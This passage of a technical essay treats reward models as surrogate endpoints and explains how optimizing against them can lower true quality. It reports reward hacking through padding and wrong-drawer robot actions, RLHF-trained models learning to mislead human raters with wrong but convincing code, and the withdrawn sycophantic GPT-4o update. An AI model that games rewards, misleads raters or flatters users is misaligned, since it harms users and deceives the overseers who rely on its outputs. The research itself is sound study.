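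The reward model's accuracy was high because the logged responses contained similar amounts of padding. Padding accounted for only 9 percent of the variance in their scores, so a serious mistake about its value reduced accuracy only slightly. A mistake about a feature lowers held-out accuracy less when that feature varies little among the logged responses, but training can change any feature, including those that vary little in the logs.

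Whether quality rises with this score depends on how a developer optimizes against it. Best-of-n selection can only choose among responses the model already produces, and these vary far more in detail than in padding. Best-of-16 would raise the average score by about 1.85 and average quality by about 1.65. The ideal reweighting of responses would also improve quality, because it would raise detail ten times as much as padding. The same reward model, with the same accuracy, is therefore a good surrogate for one kind of policy change and a harmful one for another.

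A real training run might still end up adding padding, because useful detail requires knowledge the policy may not have, while padding raises the score on almost any prompt. Once the policy has no more detail to add, each unit of padding raises the score by 1 and lowers quality by 0.2. If the policy first gained 1 unit of detail, 5 units of padding would return quality to its starting level and leave the score 6 points higher than at the start.

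A penalty on KL divergence discourages padding. The starting policy would almost never write responses with 3 added units of padding, so a policy that produces them has a divergence of at least 45, compared with 4.5 for adding 3 units of detail. A strict enough limit on divergence would rule out the padded policy. Mathematical bounds on the loss from optimization are based on this idea.

### Conditions that rule out the paradox

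Three conditions together guarantee that a policy change which raises the score does not lower average quality:

1. The whole distribution of scores improves. For every value s, the new policy has at least as large a share of responses scoring above s as the starting policy.
2. Among the starting policy's responses, average quality never falls as the score rises.
3. At every score, the new policy's responses are on average at least as good as the starting policy's.

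According to Ma and colleagues, the last two conditions come from a 2011 paper by Wu, He and Geng. The first is a precise definition of what it means for treatment to improve S, the surrogate. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) also uses three conditions to exclude the paradox.

To see why the conditions are sufficient, write p₀(s) and p₁(s) for the shares of the starting and new policies' responses that score s, and f₀(s) and f₁(s) for the average quality of those responses. The effect on T splits into two sums over all scores:

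effect on T = Σ f₀(s) · [p₁(s) − p₀(s)] + Σ [f₁(s) − f₀(s)] · p₁(s).

The first sum measures the effect of moving responses to different scores while the quality at each score stays the same. It cannot be negative if responses move up and quality never falls with the score. The second sum measures the change in quality at each score, which condition 3 prevents from being negative. (A similar argument works if condition 2 holds for the new policy instead of the starting one.)

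| Condition | Evidence it needs | In the padding example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score distribution improves | Scores alone | Holds: every score rises by 3 |
| 2. Quality rises with score | Quality labels from one policy, covering the scores that both policies reach | Holds: each point goes with 0.89 more quality |
| 3. No loss at equal scores | Quality labels from both policies | Fails: new responses are 3.27 worse at equal scores |

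Condition 1 is the only condition a developer can check from scores alone, and a higher average score does not guarantee that it holds. In the earlier three-category example, the average of S rose while the recovery rate fell. Checking condition 1 would have exposed the problem, because the share of patients above the lowest category dropped from 90 to 75 percent.

Held-out accuracy is relevant to condition 2. High accuracy makes it plausible that quality rises with the score over the range where the test set has many responses, but gives little evidence that it does so at the highest scores.

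Checking condition 3 requires true labels on the new policy's responses, so no test on logged data can establish it. The condition is a one-sided version of full capture. The matched comparison described earlier, in which people compare equally scored responses from the two policies, would test it. Failing the test doesn't prove that the policy got worse, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the padding example, a policy that adds 2 units of detail and 1 of padding raises the score by 3 and quality by 1.8. Its responses are still 0.87 worse than the starting policy's at equal scores, so a developer who insisted on condition 3 would reject a clear improvement.

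VanderWeele's conditions are similar but must hold separately at every value of the common causes of S and T. Investigators usually haven't measured all of these causes, so they cannot confirm the conditions from data. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed quantities. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes a 2020 version by Yin and colleagues as sufficient and "almost necessary". Ma and colleagues explain that their own test is almost necessary in the sense that, when it fails, the paradox does occur in some other process that would produce the same data. More recently, Hsiao and colleagues examined how far the assumptions for using a surrogate from one study in another can be violated before the paradox becomes a risk.

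If a developer does have labels from both policies, Hughes and colleagues provide a simple way to summarize them. They write U_T for the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a better T than a randomly chosen control patient, with ties counting as half, and U_S for the same probability with S. The surrogate's bias is

δ = U_T − U_S.

When two policies are compared, U_T is the new policy's win rate according to people, and U_S is its win rate according to the score. In the padding example, δ = U_T − U_S = 0.34 − 0.98 = −0.64. In their simulations, Hughes and colleagues treat a surrogate as valid if δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the padded policy had met that standard with the same 98 percent win rate according to the score, its win rate according to people would have been at least 88 percent.

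### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true endpoint. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these pairs and held out the rest. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each smaller model with best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

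The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The first row of the table gives their fitted curves, and the other rows follow from them by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
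| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain returns to zero | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Both α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, α measures how much each step away from the starting policy helps at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit wears off. Beyond the peak, quality falls as the score rises, which is a surrogate paradox relative to the policy at the peak. Quality drops below its starting level only past twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

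Best-of-n is unlikely to bring quality back down to its starting level, because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly. If quality peaked at n = 1,000, it would return to that level only at about 50 billion samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, by contrast, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence to reach its peak, so the same KL distance does not represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

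Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.79.

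More preference data also improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same data did not improve it.

Two other changes, a larger policy and a KL penalty, helped less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

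They also expected two reward models with equal held-out loss to withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size or amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. The set-up favoured this result because all the reward models shared an architecture with the gold model and learned from labels without noise, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Lai and colleagues' two judges had different training histories, and the policies trained against them diverged even though the judges were nearly equally accurate.

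Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so past the point where it helps. Random error in the scores does not explain the decline, because they show that if the score were true quality plus independent normal noise, quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly.

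This explanation suggests collecting new labels as the policy changes. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of β · d · log k. With β = 0.4, d = 4 and four rounds, the extra gain is about 2.2. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

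The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's responses. The type of curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not enough to make a score safe to optimize.

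### A rubric experiment from 2026

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with newer models and a different kind of reward. Each prompt had a rubric, which is a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen3-8B on this reward with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt.

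Every 20 steps, the policy answered a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. Sonnet's scores served as the gold score. Sonnet was not used for the training reward because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

In the medical run, the policy answered 1,000 difficult health questions that had rubrics written by physicians. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score rose steadily for another 360 steps, reaching 72 percent, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

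The decline in the medical run was small, with the gold score averaging 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600. The peak is also the highest of 30 measurements, so it is probably partly due to chance. A second run on science questions is more convincing because the gold score fell from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

The stronger judge is also a language model and can make mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would change the size of the gap but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the policy did, so they examined the responses. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. A real loss of quality is therefore more likely than judge error.

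Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that a policy could not rely on any one criterion to earn reward. With about half the criteria left out, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. The method hardly changed the peak scores, and the science score still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Each condition had only one training run.

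The training judge's score also barely distinguished the policies. At step 600, its pass rates for the policies trained with and without the method differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But according to the stronger judge, the policy trained with half the criteria left out met 7.3 percentage points more of the science criteria.

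## How far held-out error limits the loss after optimization

A held-out test on the starting policy's responses can bound the damage from optimization if the optimization is mild and the test measures the right kind of error. Best-of-n selection is the most favourable case, because every response it returns comes from the starting policy. The analysis here also assumes, in favour of held-out testing, that the test uses the same prompts as the selection and that its quality labels contain no mistakes.

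### The cap on best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a response only if that response is among the n samples. If the starting policy produces it with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is at most np. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as before.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y. If no two responses share a score, it is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a random response from the starting policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When each response is very unlikely, this is close to p · n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the starting policy's probability of y. The multiplier n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ also appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). With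 n = 16, the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as likely, and a response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The cap also limits error. Suppose the score estimates quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and its mean absolute error over the starting policy's responses is ε. No response's contribution to that average can grow more than n-fold, so

mean absolute error after best-of-n ≤ nε.

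An error of 0.02 can grow to at most 0.32 at n = 16. A similar argument limits the loss of quality:

gain in T ≥ gain in S − (n − 1)ε.

If the average score rises by 0.45 in this case, average quality must have risen by at least 0.15. The developer learns this without labelling any of the selected responses. By n = 51, the allowance for error covers the whole scale, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement in quality.

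### Why accuracy does not supply the error

These bounds depend on how large the reward model's errors are on the quality scale, but pairwise accuracy measures only whether the model ranks responses correctly. Suppose three responses have qualities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. It orders every pair correctly, but its mean absolute error is 0.43. A developer would also have to use absolute ratings to convert raw scores to the quality scale, as Landesberg and Narayan do for language-model judges.

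Noise in the ratings makes small errors hard to confirm. If a single rating differs from true quality by 0.1 on average, even a perfect reward model will appear to have an error of 0.1, and 16 times that is more than the whole scale. Averaging 25 independent ratings of each response would reduce the noise to about 0.02.

Accuracy does support a weaker guarantee. Best-of-n misses the best of its n candidates only if the reward model misorders at least one of their n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 90 percent accuracy, the chance of a miss is at most 10 percent at n = 2 and 30 percent at n = 3, but the bound reaches 100 percent at n = 5. At n = 16 there are 120 pairs, so the bound is informative only if accuracy is above 99.2 percent. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

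### One worthless response in a thousand

Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the reward model's top score. The model scores all the others exactly right, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain a worthless response, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 14 percent chance of containing no such response.

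Best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever one is among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The reward model is wrong about only one response in 1,000, but quality still rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Beyond about n = 690, the selected responses are worse on average than the starting policy's, while the average score keeps rising towards 1.

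With a mean absolute error of 0.001 in this example, the cap on the error at n = 16 is 0.016. The actual error is almost exactly that, so the cap cannot be lowered much without knowing which responses the reward model gets wrong.

Training has no such built-in cap. If it continues until the policy always produces the highest-scoring response, a worthless response that started with a probability of one in a million can become the only output, even though it added at most 0.000001 to the held-out error.

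### What is proved about low error and high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad best-of-n can be for a given held-out error. They measure this error by ε, the root mean squared error over the starting policy's responses. They measure the loss as regret, which is how far average quality falls short of a chosen comparison policy's.

The result also depends on coverage, C, which reflects how rare the comparison policy's responses are under the starting policy. A comparison policy that draws only from the best 1 percent of the starting policy's responses has C = 100. When n is large enough relative to C, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on a quality scale from 0 to 1 is

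regret ≤ C/n + √n · ε.

As n grows, the sample is more likely to include a good response, which shrinks the first term, but also an overrated one, which increases the second.

The limit from squared error grows with √n instead of n, but it is not always tighter than the limit from absolute error. If the score is wrong by exactly 0.02 on every response, the limit on the error after best-of-16 is 0.08 from squared error and 0.32 from absolute error. In the rare-flaw example, the limit is 0.13 from squared error and 0.016 from absolute error.

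Huang and colleagues then show that regret as large as the second term can actually occur. For any ε up to 0.25 and almost any n, they construct a problem in which the held-out error is at most ε and coverage is good, but best-of-n still has a regret of about √n · ε. So a low error on the starting policy's responses cannot rule out high regret when n is large. Even with the best choice of n, regret is only guaranteed to stay below about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.02, that limit is 0.16, at an n of about 63.

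Their remedy is a form of regularization, which limits how far the output can move from the starting policy. It raises a response's probability only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to responses below the threshold. Its guaranteed bound on the loss is about √C · ε, or 0.06 in the same example, and does not grow with n. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the performance of best-of-n improved and then declined as n increased, while that of the new method did not decline.

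Regularization cannot remove all of the loss. For any method that works from samples and scores, there is some problem in which regret is at least ¼√C · ε, which is 0.05 when C = 100 and ε = 0.02. Reaching the best guarantee also requires setting the regularization strength from C and ε, which a developer may not know.

These results all concern the worst case, so they do not show how often real reward models have errors in such damaging places. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be too pessimistic.

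### Correlation and distance from the starting policy

A guarantee can also assume a correlation between the score and true quality, which is closer to what held-out accuracy measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider scores that have a positive correlation ρ with true quality under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimization of such a score that lowers true quality below that of the starting policy.

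In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic. The true aim was short commutes, but the score was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. After optimization, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

Their bound measures S and T in standard deviations under the starting policy. The part of the score that quality does not account for, S − ρT, then has a variance of 1 − ρ². A new policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the new policy's responses. Therefore

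gain in T ≥ [gain in S − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ.

A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n. Substituting this into the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues gives the correlation at which best-of-n cannot lower average quality. The table assumes that the scores for a prompt are normally distributed.

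| n | Gain in S (standard deviations) | χ² | Correlation needed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.76 | 77% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | 0.99 | 95% |

The last column uses the earlier conversion between correlation and accuracy. It is only a rough guide, because the conversion assumes joint normality and the bound does not. Under this conversion, 90 percent accuracy guarantees that best-of-16 raises quality by at least 0.98 standard deviations. With 75 percent accuracy, quality could fall by 0.2 standard deviations.

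This result is much more favorable to held-out testing than the one based on counting misordered pairs, but it requires the true correlation, which a sample can overstate. In the rare-flaw example, the true correlation is 0.994, and best-of-1,000 still lowers average quality by 0.13, within the 0.21 that the bound allows. The table's threshold does not apply because the scores there are spread evenly. A developer who rated 300 responses would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no worthless ones, in which case they would measure a correlation of exactly 1.

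For trained policies, the bound soon becomes useless. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 10 means a χ² of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the average score would then have to rise by 46 standard deviations before the bound could guarantee an improvement. Long answers easily reach a KL divergence of 10 because small changes multiply. A 500-word answer reaches it if each word is typically 2 percent more likely than before training.

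Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing χ² instead of KL during training, because χ² increases more than KL when the trained policy favors responses that the starting policy would rarely produce. If the one-in-1,000 flaw grows to three quarters of the output, KL is 4.6 and χ² is about 560.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and χ² penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true endpoint. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using some penalty than for preferring χ². The best setting of each penalty was also chosen using the true endpoint, which a developer could not observe.

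The theorem guarantees that true quality has risen if the right-hand side is positive, but a penalized policy may not meet that condition. For agents that act over many steps, the penalty also has to cover the situations the agent reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing changes in single actions generally can't guarantee an improvement when an agent acts over many steps. For single chatbot replies, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

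A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticizes this approach for optimizing against one fixed score. The follow-up instead looks for a policy that does well across all scores with a given correlation to the true reward.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Training can also improve the policy very little without making it worse. Razin and colleagues show that a policy can improve extremely slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. Policy gradient methods adjust a response's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If the common responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the reward model may rank them perfectly, but their scores are so close to the average that the policy hardly changes.

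Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. In a simpler setting, where each response has its own logit, they also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve the policy faster than a perfect one if it scores one excellent response much higher than everything else.

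To test this, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, using another reward model as the true endpoint. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of preference data. They had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ordered 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the starting policy's outputs. The sixth was the true endpoint with the gaps between scores compressed, so its accuracy was 100 percent but its reward variance was only 0.11. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

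After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses. The negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy does harm, because there were only six reward models and one was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

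At first, training against some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward even faster than training against the true reward itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under these models and could decline. How much accuracy matters therefore depends partly on how long training lasts. It also depends on the optimization method, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and is unaffected by their variance.

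Reward variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between starting policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in true reward.

### Errors hidden in an average

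A reward model can have a low average error and still be seriously wrong about one type of response. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in robotics. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images. Of the starting policy's attempts, 17 percent succeeded, 14 percent opened the wrong drawer, and the rest failed in other ways, mostly by making little progress.

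Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0 percent of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 53.9 percent, little better than a coin flip. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Wrong-drawer attempts make up 17 percent of failures, so they have little influence on the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that figure would still have been about 76 percent.

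Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8 to 24 percent after training against Robometer, compared with 10 percent after training on task completion.

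The ideal reweighting explains why both rates rose. Under weak optimization, a type of response becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all responses. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both therefore became more common during training, replacing low-scoring failures. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work identified the same condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

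This gives developers a check they can run before training. They label the starting policy's responses by type, score them, and compare the average score of each harmful type with that of the responses it could replace. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts per check. They used it to predict whether wrong-object failures would increase in nine studies and were right in all nine, with seven of the predictions made before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements. Training then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

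The check works only for types of failure that someone has labeled and that the starting policy already produces. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 512 would contain no examples of it 60 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the more general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization.

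### Guarantees over a stated range of shifts

Medical statisticians have begun to state similar limits explicitly. No trial observes the same patient under both treatments, so the data are compatible with many relationships between a patient's treatment effect on the surrogate S and on the true endpoint T. Earlier methods often assumed one convenient relationship. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* instead defines a set of plausible relationships and looks for the transformation of the surrogate that performs best in the worst case.

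The method measures performance by how much the transformed surrogate reduces the mean squared error in predicting each patient's treatment effect on T. Ignoring the surrogate gives a score of zero. If the worst-case score is above zero, the effects on the transformed surrogate and on T are positively aligned, on average, under every relationship in the set. If no transformation achieves this, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight to zero. That result means the data cannot support a guarantee, but the surrogate may still be valid.

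The guarantee covers only relationships inside the chosen set. Positive alignment across patients also does not rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, which concerns average effects, unless further conditions hold.

Applying the result to a new population requires a bounded density ratio, meaning that no type of patient can be more than a fixed number of times as common there as in the original trial. Patients with the same characteristics must also respond the same way in both populations. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since it makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. The second requirement is easier to meet for a reward model, because a given response has the same score and quality whichever policy wrote it.

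The density ratio is the harder requirement for a trained policy, because training increases the probability of whatever scores well, whereas a hospital's patients do not change in order to raise their predicted benefit. A developer can measure how far the policy has moved by computing π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for any response the new policy produces. But once common responses have ratios in the thousands, a small average error on the starting policy's responses no longer limits the error on the new policy's responses, so the developer has to collect new quality labels.

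## When the human label is itself a surrogate

New labels on a policy's current responses help only if raters can tell how much a response benefits the user. The reward score S predicts a rater's label L, which is itself a surrogate for the true endpoint T, the benefit to the user. Held-out accuracy compares S with L, so it provides no evidence about T unless someone has separately shown that L tracks T.

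The arrhythmia trial could have had the same two links. Suppose software had counted the extra heartbeats on the portable recordings and always matched a cardiologist's count. It would have correctly shown that flecainide suppressed the beats, and more patients would still have died on the drug than on placebo.

Medicine defines benefit by how a patient feels, functions or survives, which does not include agreement between two doctors about a recording. Doctors usually learn how a patient feels only from the patient, so a subjective report can be a true endpoint when it concerns the person's own state. But a rater who labels a program correct is judging something outside themselves and can be mistaken. A user's thumbs-up is harder to classify because it reports real satisfaction, but often with advice the user has not yet acted on.

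### How errors pass along the chain

On a fixed set of response pairs, the share that the reward model orders wrongly is at most the sum of the error rates at the two links. If the reward model disagrees with the label on 10 percent of pairs, and the label favours the less beneficial response on 10 percent, the reward model orders at most 20 percent of pairs wrongly. If both figures are 25 percent and the errors fall on different pairs, the reward model orders half the pairs wrongly, which is no better than chance.

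A policy change has no such limit, because its relative effects multiply:

(effect on T / effect on S) = (effect on L / effect on S) × (effect on T / effect on L).

Suppose a reward model reproduces raters' scores exactly, and raters give 2 extra points for a confident tone. Training makes every answer confident, so S and L both rise by 2. One answer in five is wrong, and users who would have double-checked those answers now act on them, which reduces the benefit of each wrong answer by 3 points. The average benefit falls by 0.6. The first ratio is 1 and the second is −0.3, so benefit falls by 0.3 points for each point of reward gained.

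A more accurate reward model can improve only the first ratio. Averaging several raters' labels reduces random noise but not a bias that the raters share. If the checks described in earlier sections (matched comparisons, mean residuals and random audits) use ratings as T, they can't detect that bias either, and the policy in this example would pass all of them.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

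Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both links in the same experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They are a different team from the one that trained reward models on flipped labels. They chose two tasks with known answers, so T was correctness.

In the first task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per program. Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests,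 because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
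|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. Based on the approval and error figures, wrong programs would account for nearly all of the 14.3-point rise in approval if correctness had not changed at all. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, which left them less accurate than a coin flip.

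In programming, the reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A developer who judged the reward by its agreement with people would therefore have had little reason to reject it. But the raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with correctness.

Raters checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the starting model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but raters could find its error by reading the code.

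When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, correctness improved, and false approvals increased much less than under the original rewards. This supports their explanation that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses shared by the original rewards and the raters.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the effect came largely from faults in the training code. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it, and that the reward models never saw the story. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When they reran the original training,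 their models chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up does not support so strong a claim. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near guessing is still a poor surrogate.

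*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that many companies shorten texts in training, and that it withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes. The second point is a reasonable description of hurried raters. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

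The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input limit, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human ratings, so nobody has tested whether raters approve more of the wrong answers that remain after the reading task is repaired. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly ordinary training with paid raters produces misleading behaviour.

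### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts the company published, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

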